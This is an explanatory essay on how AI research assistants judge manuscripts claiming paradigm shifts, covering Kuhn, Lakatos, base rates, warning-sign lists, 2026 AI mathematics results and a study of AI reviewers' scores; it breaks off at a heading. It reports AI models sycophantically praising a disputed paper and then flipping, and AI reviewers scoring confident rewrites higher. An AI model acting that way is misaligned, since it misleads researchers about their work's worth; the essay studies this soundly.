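# How AI research assistants should evaluate manuscripts that claim paradigm shifts

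## What is a paradigm shift, and what does judging one involve?

A paradigm shift is the replacement of a scientific field's shared framework of theories, methods and standards with a new one. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the phrase this sense in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), and the usual example is the move from Earth-centred to Sun-centred astronomy. Researchers have claimed many such shifts since, and some of these claims now reach an AI research assistant before any colleague has read them. Typically, a researcher uploads a manuscript that proposes in its abstract new foundations for a field such as quantum mechanics or economics, and asks how good it is. The answer may help the researcher decide whether to spend three more years on the idea.

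Physics already has a similar case. Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, mentions a researcher who reports having worked out a new approach to quantum gravity (a theory that would join gravity to quantum mechanics) with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. No experiment can test the proposal, and no computer can check it as it would a formal proof. Astra's ability to calculate is hardly in doubt. It solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems that the theoretical physicist Suvrat Raju and colleagues had collected, and it found mistakes in some of the human solutions. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes the problems as minor but real findings, each about a day's work for a top physicist. Astra's solutions could be compared with answers people had already worked out, which isn't possible for a proposed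 new foundation of physics.

Editors and readers also have much more to read than they used to. The preprint server arXiv, where physicists and mathematicians post papers before peer review, received about 9,900 submissions in September 2016 and about 40,400 in September 2026, according to *No. 028* (Torres, 2026). arXiv now accepts at most two a month from any one person. *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* (Jones, 2026) connects the cap with the low-quality work that AI has made easy to produce. That volume gives editors and readers an obvious reason to let a model do the first sorting.

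### How one framework replaces another

Most research, in Kuhn's account, is normal science, in which a community takes its framework for granted and uses it to solve puzzles. Puzzles that no one manages to solve are called anomalies. If enough of them accumulate, or a few look serious enough, researchers lose confidence in the framework and the field enters a crisis. A revolution follows if they adopt a rival framework. The revolution need not be large. X-rays upset the physicists who worked on radiation and cathode rays, but astronomers could add them to what they already knew and carry on.

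Eighteenth-century chemistry went through the whole sequence. Chemists held that materials burn because they contain phlogiston, a substance that escapes in the fire. This theory explained several reactions that produce acids, why enclosed air shrinks when something burns in it, and why metals resemble one another far more than their ores do (all metals were thought to contain phlogiston). But it had trouble explaining why metals get heavier when they burn if they are losing phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier proposed that burning materials combine with oxygen from the air, which explained the added weight.

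Before Lavoisier, chemists regarded explaining the qualities of substances, such as why some are acidic and others metallic, as part of their job. When they adopted his chemistry, they gave up the "principles" they had used to explain these qualities, and lost the explanations too. For much of the nineteenth century, Kuhn observes, chemists did not count failure to explain such qualities against a theory. They had changed their standard for judging theories along with the theory itself. Quantum mechanics later brought the old question back, and chemists now answer it very successfully.

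Kuhn called this relation between frameworks incommensurability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains as the lack of a common measure. Rival camps disagree about which problems matter and what would count as solving them, so each side defends its framework by that framework's own standards. Such arguments can persuade, but they cannot compel anyone who rejects those standards. Kuhn concluded that these disputes have "no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community."

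Judging a claimed paradigm shift is difficult for an AI reviewer, a language model asked to assess a manuscript and usually to score it. Any sense the model has of good work comes largely from the existing literature, and a manuscript may fall short by the standards its author wants to replace. But someone who has written a worthless manuscript can also claim that it was judged by the wrong standards.

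### Criteria that guide without deciding

Critics accused Kuhn of turning theory choice into mob psychology. He answered in a 1977 essay, *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, with five characteristics of a good theory, all of which he took to be standard:

- accuracy: its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations;
- consistency: it contradicts neither itself nor the accepted theories in neighbouring areas;
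- scope: its consequences reach well beyond the observations it was built to explain;
- simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look unrelated;
- fruitfulness: it discloses new phenomena, or new relations among known ones.

Competent people apply each criterion differently, and the criteria conflict. Kuhn's main illustration is Copernicus, whose Sun-centred system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one until Johannes Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. It was plainly worse on consistency, because a moving Earth contradicted the accepted explanation of why stones fall and how water pumps work. Whether it was simpler depended on what one counted. Calculating a planet's position took about as much labour in either system, but Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the rough pattern of the planets' motions, including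 their occasional backward drift, while Ptolemy needed two. An astronomer in 1550 could have applied every criterion properly and still rejected Copernicus. The chemists faced a similar conflict, because the oxygen theory better explained the measured weights, while the phlogiston theory better explained why metals are alike.

Kuhn therefore treated the criteria as values that inform a judgement. The philosopher Samir Okasha argued that this conceded too little. Suppose accuracy ranks three theories A, B, C, simplicity ranks them B, C, A, and scope ranks them C, A, B. Two criteria then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so a majority vote among the criteria goes in a circle. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from the theory of voting, generalises the problem by showing that, with three or more options, no rule for merging rankings satisfies a short list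 of reasonable conditions. On Okasha's reading, the criteria cannot determine the choice at all. Alexandru Marcoci and James Nguyen reply, in *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice*, that the threat disappears once one takes seriously the subjective element that Kuhn had always allowed. The theorem, in this form, also concerns only rankings. A reviewer who can say how much more accurate one theory is has more information than a ranking provides, though somebody must still decide how much simplicity to give up for greater accuracy.

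The opposite complaint is that values are too weak a basis for choosing between theories. The University of Pittsburgh's seminar notes, *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011* (2011), set out the charge that Kuhn leaves theory choice without any grounding in fact, and call his essay deeply flawed. That seems to underrate the role he gave to accuracy, which ties a theory to observation and which he thought the most nearly decisive of the five values.

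### Predicting new facts or absorbing old failures

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted a firmer standard, and in a radio talk, *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he proposed judging whole research programmes instead of single hypotheses. A programme has a hard core, such as Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation, and around it a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that researchers adjust when observations don't match predictions.

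For Lakatos, counterexamples do not separate good programmes from bad ones, because every programme has them. Newton's theory could not properly explain the Moon's motion when he published it, and the physicist Walter Kaufmann produced measurements against Einstein's relativity within a year of its appearance. Lakatos looked instead for the prediction of new facts. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around the turn of the year 1758–59, and it did, after both men were dead. Lakatos called a programme that predicts new facts progressive. In a degenerating programme, theorists only accommodate facts that are already known. His example was Marxism, whose defenders explained each failed prediction after the event. *Science as Successful Prediction*, an outline of his fuller theory, states the requirement more exactly. A new theory must have corroborated excess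 empirical content, which means that it predicts more than its rival and that some of the extra predictions prove correct.

An assistant can apply only part of this to a new manuscript, since the surplus is usually still untested. Lakatos asked for leniency towards young programmes, which may need decades before they predict anything. But a reader can immediately check whether the author names an observation on which the old and new theories disagree, or whether every fact in the manuscript was known before the theory existed. Kuhn disagreed with Lakatos about how rational revolutions are, but he too held that a successful new theory must somewhere yield predictions that differ from its predecessor's. He also noted that new theories about phenomena already well explained seldom win acceptance, because there are no empirical grounds for preferring them.

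Lakatos also pointed out that people have been totally committed to absurd beliefs, while Newton never believed that bodies attract each other at a distance. An author's certainty is therefore no evidence for the theory.

### Explaining why the old framework worked

Near the end of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn names two conditions that scientists want to see met before they embrace a new paradigm. It must seem to resolve some outstanding and generally recognised problem that nothing else resolves, and it must promise to preserve a relatively large part of the field's existing problem-solving ability. These conditions limit how far an author can go in rejecting the standards of the old framework.

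Anyone can check that relativity meets the second condition. Newton gives the momentum of a body as its mass times its velocity, mv. Einstein gives mv/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. The Earth moves round the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and at that speed the two formulas differ by about five parts in a billion. At nine tenths of the speed of light they differ by a factor of 2.3. Relativity therefore explains why Newton's theory worked so well and where it fails. Kuhn denied that this comparison derives Newton's laws from Einstein's, because "mass" means something different in each theory. Newton's mass is conserved, while Einstein's can be converted into energy. But Kuhn accepted that the comparison explains why Newton's laws had seemed to work.

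A reviewer can fairly demand that explanation of any manuscript, whatever its author thinks of current standards. Planetary positions and the weights of burnt metals remain facts even when a field changes its standards for a good explanation. But Lavoisier's chemistry lost some of the old theory's real successes, and a reviewer who insisted on keeping them all would have rejected it. It seems reasonable to ask that the new theory recover most of what the old one predicted and that the author be open about the rest. Kuhn's account does not justify dismissing a century of measurements as irrelevant merely because they belong to the old paradigm.

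### How loosely authors use the phrase

Few of the papers that announce a paradigm shift come close to this. Crow, in *Paradigm shift 101*, searched the news for the term and found it applied to films made to win Oscars, Catholic doctrine and Justin Trudeau. Scholarly usage is only slightly stricter. Laws (2013), in *Negativland*, counted article titles containing "paradigm shift" and found 77 in 2003, 198 in 2011 and more than 1,400 between 2002 and 2012. The count doesn't adjust for the growth of the literature, but the literature grew much more slowly. More than 70 of the titles were in psychology, over nine years, and Laws doubts that the field had even one paradigm shift in that time.

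*Disputed definitions* (Bownds, 2008) quotes an earlier count from a *Nature* news feature. The phrase "paradigm shift" appeared in the titles or abstracts of 30 papers in leading journals in 1991 and 124 in 1998, and very few of those papers collected more than 10 citations. The feature's reporter also went back to scientists who had used the phrase. The oncologist Stuart Calderwood had applied it to the discovery that heat shock proteins, which cells need to survive, also work outside the cell. He now thought he might have misused it, since the finding added to earlier knowledge without overturning any. Arvid Carlsson stood by his own use. Biologists had believed that cells communicate almost entirely by electrical signals and came to accept that they do so mainly by chemical ones. Carlsson's work on dopamine was instrumental in that change and won him a Nobel Prize.

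A reviewer learns very little from an author's announcement of a revolution, because fields differ in how freely they use such language and promotional wording has become more common. In BMJ's *Hyperbole in surgical manuscripts* (2019), the surgeon Wim Ceelen reports that surgery ranks first for the use of "paradigm shift" in titles, while authors in physics and philosophy are much more careful with the phrase. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023), in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications of National Institutes of Health–Funded Research*, examined almost 2.4 million abstracts from 1985 to 2020 and found that 133 of 139 promotional adjectives had become more common. Chatbots have probably added to this trend. Times Higher Education's *AI's hyperbole 'making journal abstracts harder to read'* (2025) reports on an analysis of more than 820,000 arXiv abstracts in which words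 like "unprecedented" became more frequent after the launch of ChatGPT.

### What a language model adds

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further, partly on people's ratings, to give helpful answers. Researchers use these models on manuscripts in two main ways. A journal, conference or author can use one as an AI reviewer, which reads the manuscript once and returns comments and a score. An author can also discuss the manuscript with one over many turns, as with a colleague.

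Both uses expose the model to framing, the way a manuscript presents its content, including how confident it sounds and how much novelty and scope its author claims. Framing also includes the balance between hedges, words such as "may" and "suggests" that weaken a claim, and boosters, words such as "clearly" and "proves" that strengthen it. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* cites studies in which hedges became rarer over time in *Science* and in biochemistry articles, while boosters became more common in the biochemistry articles. Conversation adds the risk of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user more than the evidence warrants.

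A researcher's blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop*, describes how AI models respond to a *Nature* paper by Aziz and Howl. The paper argues that classical gravity can produce entanglement, a quantum link between particles. This is a radical claim because physicists had hoped to use such entanglement as a sign that gravity itself is quantum. The blogger writes that a model given the paper will probably call it impressive and groundbreaking. When told that the paper contains at least two significant mistakes, the model does not find them, but when shown a critique that the blogger helped to write, it agrees that the paper is fatally flawed. This is an informal trial by a party to the dispute, and newer models may do better. Still, whoever is right about gravity, the model either endorsed a mistaken radical claim at first or dismissed a correct one at the end.

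An assistant can endorse a radical claim that is wrong or dismiss one that is right. It could avoid the first error completely by rejecting every such claim, and the second by endorsing every one. Since most revolutionary claims are wrong, an assistant that rejected them all would usually be right. But while a mistaken endorsement wastes the author's years and other people's attention, it tends to come to light when somebody checks the work. A false dismissal can prevent that checking. Kuhn thought this nearly happened to Copernicus. He argued that if Kepler or someone else had not found reasons other than accuracy to prefer a Sun-centred system, nobody would have made it accurate, and the work might have been forgotten.

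## How likely is a revolutionary claim to be right?

Before reading a manuscript, a reviewer can consider the base rate, which is the share of manuscripts of its kind that turn out to be right. No one seems to have measured this rate for revolutionary claims, in which an author says the work overturns an accepted framework. It must be low, because a field rarely replaces its framework, while any number of authors can claim to have replaced it.

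Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, fixes how far new evidence should move a reviewer from that starting point. In its odds form it reads:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

Odds of 1 to 999 mean one sound manuscript for every 999 unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence appears when a claim is true than when it is false. If a reviewer approves 90% of sound manuscripts and 20% of unsound ones, an approval has a likelihood ratio of 90/20, or 4.5. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

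### Ten sound manuscripts in ten thousand

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 manuscripts claim a revolution and 10 of them are sound. A reviewer who approves 90% of sound manuscripts and 20% of unsound ones will approve 9 of the 10 sound manuscripts and 1,998 of the 9,990 unsound ones. Only 9 of the 2,007 approved manuscripts, or 0.4%, are sound. The review is informative, since approval improves the odds that a manuscript is sound from 1:999 to 1:222, but an approved manuscript is still almost certainly wrong.

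Suppose a second check passes 90% of sound manuscripts and only 1% of unsound ones, with errors independent of the reviewer's. On average, 8.1 sound manuscripts and about 20 unsound ones pass both checks, so 29% of those that pass are sound. The share is this high almost entirely because the second check approves so few unsound manuscripts. If it passed every sound manuscript instead of 90%, the share would rise only to 31%. Together, though, the two checks reject about two of the ten sound manuscripts.

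The 29% figure assumes that the two checks are independent. The actual share depends on how often the second check passes unsound manuscripts that the reviewer has already passed. Suppose the second check still passes only 1% of all unsound manuscripts, about 100 of them, but the reviewer also passed every one of them. Then about 100 unsound manuscripts pass both checks instead of 20, and the sound share drops from 29% to 7.5%. If the second check always repeats the reviewer's verdict, the share stays at 0.4%, however many times one runs it.

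Two AI reviewers may be closer to one reviewer repeated than to two independent ones, because their developers train them on much of the same text. Two runs of the same model are even less independent. *Even more on AI and math* describes a researcher who faced this problem with an AI-generated proof. The proof settled an open question in the researcher's own area, but the intuition behind it was hard to see. The researcher and a colleague had the AI look for faults in the proof and check many examples, and it found no faults. Mostly because of these checks, the researcher came to suspect that the proof was correct, but still decided to prove the result by hand. That seems right to me, though it takes more work, because the AI's checks should raise the probability that the proof is correct by less than independent checks would.

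### Evidence in the claim, the manner and the route

Evidence about a manuscript can come from the claim itself, such as a failed derivation or a successful prediction; from the author's manner, such as a comparison with Galileo; or from how the manuscript arrived, whether through a journal, a colleague's recommendation or an unsolicited email. Only the claim bears directly on whether the work is right. The other two matter because authors who write in certain ways, or send their work to certain people, have more often been wrong.

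Matt von Hippel, a former physicist who is now a science journalist, argues that whom an author chooses to show a breakthrough can be evidence about whether it is right. After he wrote for Anthropic's science blog about using AI on a serious physics problem, some readers wanted to show him what they had achieved with AI. He responded on his own blog, 4gravitons, in *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong* (2026). Scientists specialize so narrowly, he argues, that only the few people who write papers on a subject can judge a given idea about it. An author who cares about the subject will have read those papers and will know whom to ask. Von Hippel no longer does research, so someone who sends him a breakthrough probably hasn't read the field's papers, and people who haven't read them can more easily convince themselves of nonsense. He can't help as a journalist either,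 because his editors would want an independent expert to speak well of the result first.

The argument works if people with unsound manuscripts write to the wrong person more often than people with sound ones, which seems very likely. Specialists also tend to take up sound work, after which its author has no reason to write to strangers, while an unsound manuscript can circulate for years. Nobody knows how strong the effect is. If 30% of authors with unsound work and 3% of those with sound work wrote to strangers (invented figures again), the likelihood ratio would be 0.1, and the odds would fall from 1:999 to 1:9,990.

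But the letter is only indirect evidence that the author doesn't know the literature, and a specialist can see that directly in the manuscript. A specialist who has seen it should not also count the letter against the manuscript. That would be the same mistake as treating two reviewers with the same blind spot as independent.

The argument hardly applies to an AI assistant. Specialists and amateurs upload drafts to the same few systems, so receiving a manuscript is almost no evidence for or against its claim (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). An assistant can recover some of the missing information by asking the author who else works on the problem and what they thought of the draft.

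### Two lists of warning signs

In January 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, asked how a reader can decide within ten minutes whether a supposed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. Readers had asked him about a preprint that claimed a fast method for graph isomorphism, the problem of telling whether two networks have the same structure. Three commenters thought the paper looked good, and then its author retracted it. Aaronson set the identity of authors aside and considered only what a reader can infer from the text. Seven of his ten signs bear on content:

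- The author has misunderstood the question.
- The argument proves too much. Someone claims that 3SAT, a puzzle about satisfying many conditions of three parts each, takes exponential time, but the same reasoning would cover 2SAT, the two-part version, which computers solve quickly.
- The approach conflicts with a known impossibility result that the author never mentions.
- The claim shrinks. The abstract announces a proof, and by the end the method merely "seems to work".
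- The paper goes straight into technicalities and offers no new idea.
- It doesn't build on earlier work.
- The techniques look too weak for the problem.

The graph isomorphism preprint seems to have proved more than it should. Aaronson later linked to an argument that its approach, if sound, would also imply P = NP, meaning that computers can quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

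His other three signs concern style. The author doesn't use TeX, the typesetting system most mathematicians use, or spends pages on textbook material, or dwells on practical consequences and "deep philosophical implications". Aaronson objects to the philosophy because he thinks a famous problem needs no advertisement. That makes sense for P versus NP, but in a manuscript on the foundations of quantum mechanics, the philosophical implications may be the subject.

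Even the content signs call for judgement. As with Kuhn's criteria, competent readers can accept the same list and apply it differently. One commenter thought that a celebrated 2002 paper, which gave a fast test for prime numbers, would have failed three of the signs because it had no new idea, made little use of earlier work and used weak techniques. Aaronson disagreed about the first two. He saw a big new idea in the paper, substantial number theory behind it, and a reason why nobody had tried the approach before.

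*The Crackpot Index* (1998), by the mathematical physicist John Baez, mixes content and manner much more freely. Baez drew on long experience of moderating a physics newsgroup, according to the introduction to a reprint titled *A Simple Method for Rating Potentially Revolutionary Contributions to Physics*. An author starts at minus 5 and gets 1 penalty point for each statement widely agreed to be false, 2 for each vacuous one and 3 for each logical inconsistency. Misspelling Einstein adds 5 points, claiming to be on the cutting edge of a "paradigm shift" adds 10, suggesting that one deserves a Nobel prize adds 20, and comparing oneself to Galileo adds 40. The largest penalty, 50 points, is for a supposedly revolutionary theory with no concrete testable predictions.

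The index is partly a joke, and an assistant that applied it literally would get odd results. Thirteen logical inconsistencies would add fewer points than one mention of Galileo. Baez also gives 10 points for objecting that an established theory predicts correctly but doesn't explain why things happen. Lavoisier's opponents could fairly have made that objection about the qualities of metals. The 50-point item has a stronger basis because it corresponds to what Lakatos and Kuhn both asked of a new theory.

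Language models have made style a much weaker sign of whether a paper is sound. Aaronson estimated that checking whether a paper was typeset in TeX caught at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs. If the test also wrongly caught 1% of sound papers, passing it multiplied a paper's odds of being sound by 0.99/0.40, or about 2.5. Any chatbot can now typeset a manuscript, correct the spelling of Einstein's name and remove words in all capitals. When nearly every unsound paper passes, passing barely changes the odds. Polishing the prose still doesn't remove an argument's conflict with a known theorem.

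### Would the lists have rejected outsiders who were right?

Some revolutionary claims are certainly right. Aaronson names two physicists, David Deutsch and Lov Grover, who wrote breakthrough papers without TeX, and a commenter added the topologist Cliff Taubes. None of the three was an outsider, but the worry about overlooking a correct claim is greater for people who are. Aaronson feared becoming known as the reactionary who overlooked a new Ramanujan.

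Ramanujan himself did better on the more substantial tests than one might expect. He was a clerk in Madras without a degree when he wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy in 1913. But he had read Hardy's work, referred to a particular statement in it, and enclosed formulas that Hardy could examine. He had found one of the few people able to judge his results, which is what von Hippel asks of an author. Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity starts from a known difficulty in Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism and ends with predictions about the motion of electrons, though a hurried reader might mark it down for having no list of references.

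Not every outsider with sound work will be as well informed or as lucky in getting a reply. A commenter under Aaronson's list, who had published five uncited physics papers, reported that almost no academics answer letters from an unknown person. An outsider ignored by the right specialists may well start writing to the wrong ones, and von Hippel's argument would then count against them even though they had first followed his advice.

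Suppose a reviewer has a list of ten warning signs, each of which appears in only 5% of sound manuscripts, independently of the others. A reviewer who rejects every manuscript with at least one sign will reject about 40% of the sound ones, since 0.95^10 is about 0.60. Aaronson warned that a paper can fail some of his tests and be right, or pass all ten and be wrong. Reviewers can use the signs to decide what to read first, but they should reject a manuscript only if they find a fault in its argument.

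An author's professional standing is not a reliable sign that a claim is right. *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* cites two failed claims, Vinay Deolalikar's on P versus NP and the mathematician Gerhard Opfer's on the Collatz conjecture, a problem about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers. When Norbert Blum claimed in 2017 to have settled P versus NP, early reactions were favourable, including one from a Stanford mathematician, according to Slashdot's *Mathematicians Race To Debunk German Man*. Aaronson offered to bet $200,000 against the proof. Alexander Razborov, whose work Blum had built on, reportedly found that the main argument contradicted one of his own key assumptions. Blum withdrew the proof the same month.

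### Mathematics in 2026

In 2024, the claim "an AI helped me solve a famous problem" was almost always wrong. That stopped being true in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AIs, or people who relied heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

One of the year's results fits on a few lines. The Jacobian conjecture concerned polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by addition and multiplication alone. It stated that a map whose Jacobian, a determinant that measures reversibility near each point, is a non-zero constant must be reversible as a whole. In July, Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample in three variables, which Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out in full:

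F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The Jacobian of F is −2 everywhere, but F sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A reader can confirm this by hand. For example, the last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Finding the map was far harder than checking it, because 1,329 coefficients had to vanish and a typical polynomial of this degree has only 120 to adjust. The announcement came on a Sunday afternoon, and Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified the result by the next morning.

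Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Nobody could check it by hand. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had also accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged one of these checkers finishing in under 28 minutes.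 Two chatbots are seldom independent in the sense that the arithmetic of the 10,000 manuscripts requires, but these checkers were.

A reviewer who relied on lists of warning signs might well have stopped reading OpenAI's correct proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major conjecture which implies that many optimisation problems are very hard to approximate better than a standard method does. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She called the paper "horribly written" and impossible to read without AI help. She said its citations were often irrelevant, and that it invoked earlier work without explaining how that work could apply despite known impossibility results, which is close to one of the content signs on Aaronson's own list. But she also found a completely new construction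 in the paper, and the proof came with a Lean certificate.

A valid certificate for a manuscript's main claim should outweigh low prior odds. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten sound manuscripts has such a certificate and one in a million unsound manuscripts does, perhaps because the formal statement differs from the advertised one. The likelihood ratio is then 100,000, which raises the odds that the manuscript is sound from 1:999 to about 100:1. A missing certificate has a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, so it is very weak evidence against the work.

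The right base rate for such results depends on whether one is counting problems attempted or papers released. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 to its model, a success rate of roughly 9% per problem attempted. OpenAI counted only 63% of the 372 as full solutions, but within four days it had withdrawn only 3 of the proofs and repaired 14. Someone who asks the model to attack an open problem should therefore start from the 9%, while someone reading one of the released papers should start much higher. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not disclosed how many attempts had failed.

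Neither figure applies to a proposed new foundation for physics. These mathematicians and models mostly answered existing questions in their field, using accepted standards of proof. Even the spectacular results are what Kuhn called puzzle-solving within a framework. They are good evidence that an AI-assisted solution to a stated mathematical problem may be right, but much weaker evidence about an AI-assisted proposal to replace quantum mechanics.

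### Cheap manuscripts

The same tools have made it easy to produce unsound work. arXiv's monthly submissions doubled in the eight years from 2016 to 2024, then doubled again in the next two. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. A monthly cap on each author's submissions took effect on 1 October, but arXiv still received 42,000 new papers that month, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

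Not all of that growth is bad work. Gault (2026), in 404 Media, quotes arXiv on a marked increase in "dense, AI-written papers" of low value. But Gault also quotes Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, who blames a relatively small proportion of authors. Gault puts the growth in computer science at sixfold over two years, but Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, gives that figure for the artificial intelligence category alone, which fits much better with a total that only doubled.

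Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used two detection methods to estimate how much arXiv text comes from language models. The share had risen substantially in both review articles and other papers. It was higher among reviews, which arXiv had restricted in computer science, but almost six times as many model-generated papers were not reviews. These methods detect machine-written prose but don't assess whether the argument is sound. The counts also don't separate revolutionary claims from ordinary papers, so we can only guess how many papers making such claims were written by models.

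Even so, assumed numbers can illustrate the effect on the base rate. If AI doubled the number of sound revolutionary manuscripts and multiplied the unsound ones by ten, the 10 sound manuscripts in 10,000 would become 20 in roughly 100,000, about a fifth of the old share. A reviewer as accurate as before would approve 18 sound manuscripts and about 20,000 unsound ones, so sound work would be harder to find even though there was twice as much of it.

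arXiv has responded partly with evidence from the route. Since January 2026 new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address used to be enough. Its harshest penalty, however, depends on what is in the paper. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors risk a year's suspension for unchecked model output, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. arXiv still permits authors to use AI if they disclose it and the research meets its standards. An invented reference is good evidence that nobody checked the manuscript, whereas the use of AI is compatible with a great deal of checking.

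AI involvement is now weak evidence that a revolutionary claim is wrong. If 80% of unsound revolutionary manuscripts and 50% of sound ones involved AI, learning that a manuscript involved AI would multiply the odds that it is sound by about 0.6, which matters little when the base rate is one in a thousand. It is more useful to know whether a reader can check the claim. An explicit counterexample or a formal proof gives others an easy way to refute the work, and if the work survives, the odds that it is right can rise by a factor of thousands. The website Left to Solve applies this idea by letting anyone's AI agent attempt its 57,410 open mathematical problems and using a proof checker to decide which solutions count. But only 1,939 of the problems, about 3%, have a statement in Lean so far.

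Outside mathematics, checks are usually slower and less decisive. An author can still publish the data and code, or name a measurement for which the new and old theories predict different values. The researcher with a new approach to quantum gravity has no experiment to offer yet. An assistant reviewing that manuscript should keep its estimate close to the base rate, even if the model that helped write it is very good at calculation, and should tell the author which result would change that estimate.

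## Do AI reviewers reward confident framing?

Authors with strong results have good reason to sound confident, so a reviewer who gives confident papers higher scores may only be recognising good work. Researchers can separate framing from quality with matched rewrites. A language model writes a bold version and a cautious version of the same paper, with the same methods, data and results, and an AI reviewer scores each version without seeing the other. If one version consistently scores higher, the difference comes from the framing, as long as the rewriting did not change the science.

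### The same paper in two tones

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 504 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. The conference had accepted half of them and rejected the other half. Claude Opus 5 wrote every version, under instructions to keep all claims, numbers and citations and to stay close to the original length. The changes look minor. In a sample based on the researchers' own text, the results "clearly favor" one option in the confident version and "tend to favor" it in the cautious one.

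Six AI reviewers rated the papers from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted any rating above 4.5 as an acceptance. The table gives percentages of the 504 papers.

| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Same score | Accepted only in confident version | Accepted only in cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 8 | 72 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 6 | 54 | 21.0 | 2.8 |
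| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 27 | 37 | 15.1 | 10.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 52 | 9 | 39 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36 | 10 | 55 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55 | 19 | 26 | 19.6 | 7.9 |

All six reviewers gave the confident version the higher score more often than the cautious one, from 1.3 times as often for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7.0 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average differences were small, between about 0.1 and 0.8 points, and four of the six reviewers scored the two versions equally more often than they favoured the confident one. But a small difference can change the decision on a paper near the acceptance threshold. Sonnet 4.6's average scores were close to that threshold, at 4.6 for confident versions and 4.2 for cautious ones, and it accepted about 106 papers only in their confident version and 14 only in their cautious version. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL almost never changed a decision, but only because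 they accepted nearly everything.

Gemini 3.5 Flash's results are hard to interpret because its scores vary widely. When the researchers had it review the same paper ten times, its ratings had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, compared with about 0.5 for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Many of its changed decisions, in both directions, probably reflect only this variation.

Rewriting by itself does not explain the pattern. Claude also produced a native-sounding and a non-native-sounding version of every paper, both free of grammatical errors. These rewrites changed more sentences than the confidence rewrites, yet no reviewer scored one version significantly higher than the other. The difference was detectable, since GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all favoured the native-sounding version when the researchers told them to give weight to style. In a smaller test on 126 papers, all six reviewers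 more often gave the higher score to confident non-native English than to cautious native English, and the difference was significant for four of them.

All six reviewers rated the confident versions higher on soundness, significance and evidence, even though the hedged versions reported the same experiments. Only three rated the confident versions significantly clearer, so although hedging may well make a paper harder to read, clarity alone does not explain the higher scores.

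Macharla Vasu and colleagues also compared the scores that Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the original papers with human reviewers' scores. Sonnet 4.6 agreed with them most, and its scores were closer to the human average than a typical human reviewer's. A conference that chose among these models on that basis would have picked the one whose scores depended most on tone.

### Hedges and boosters

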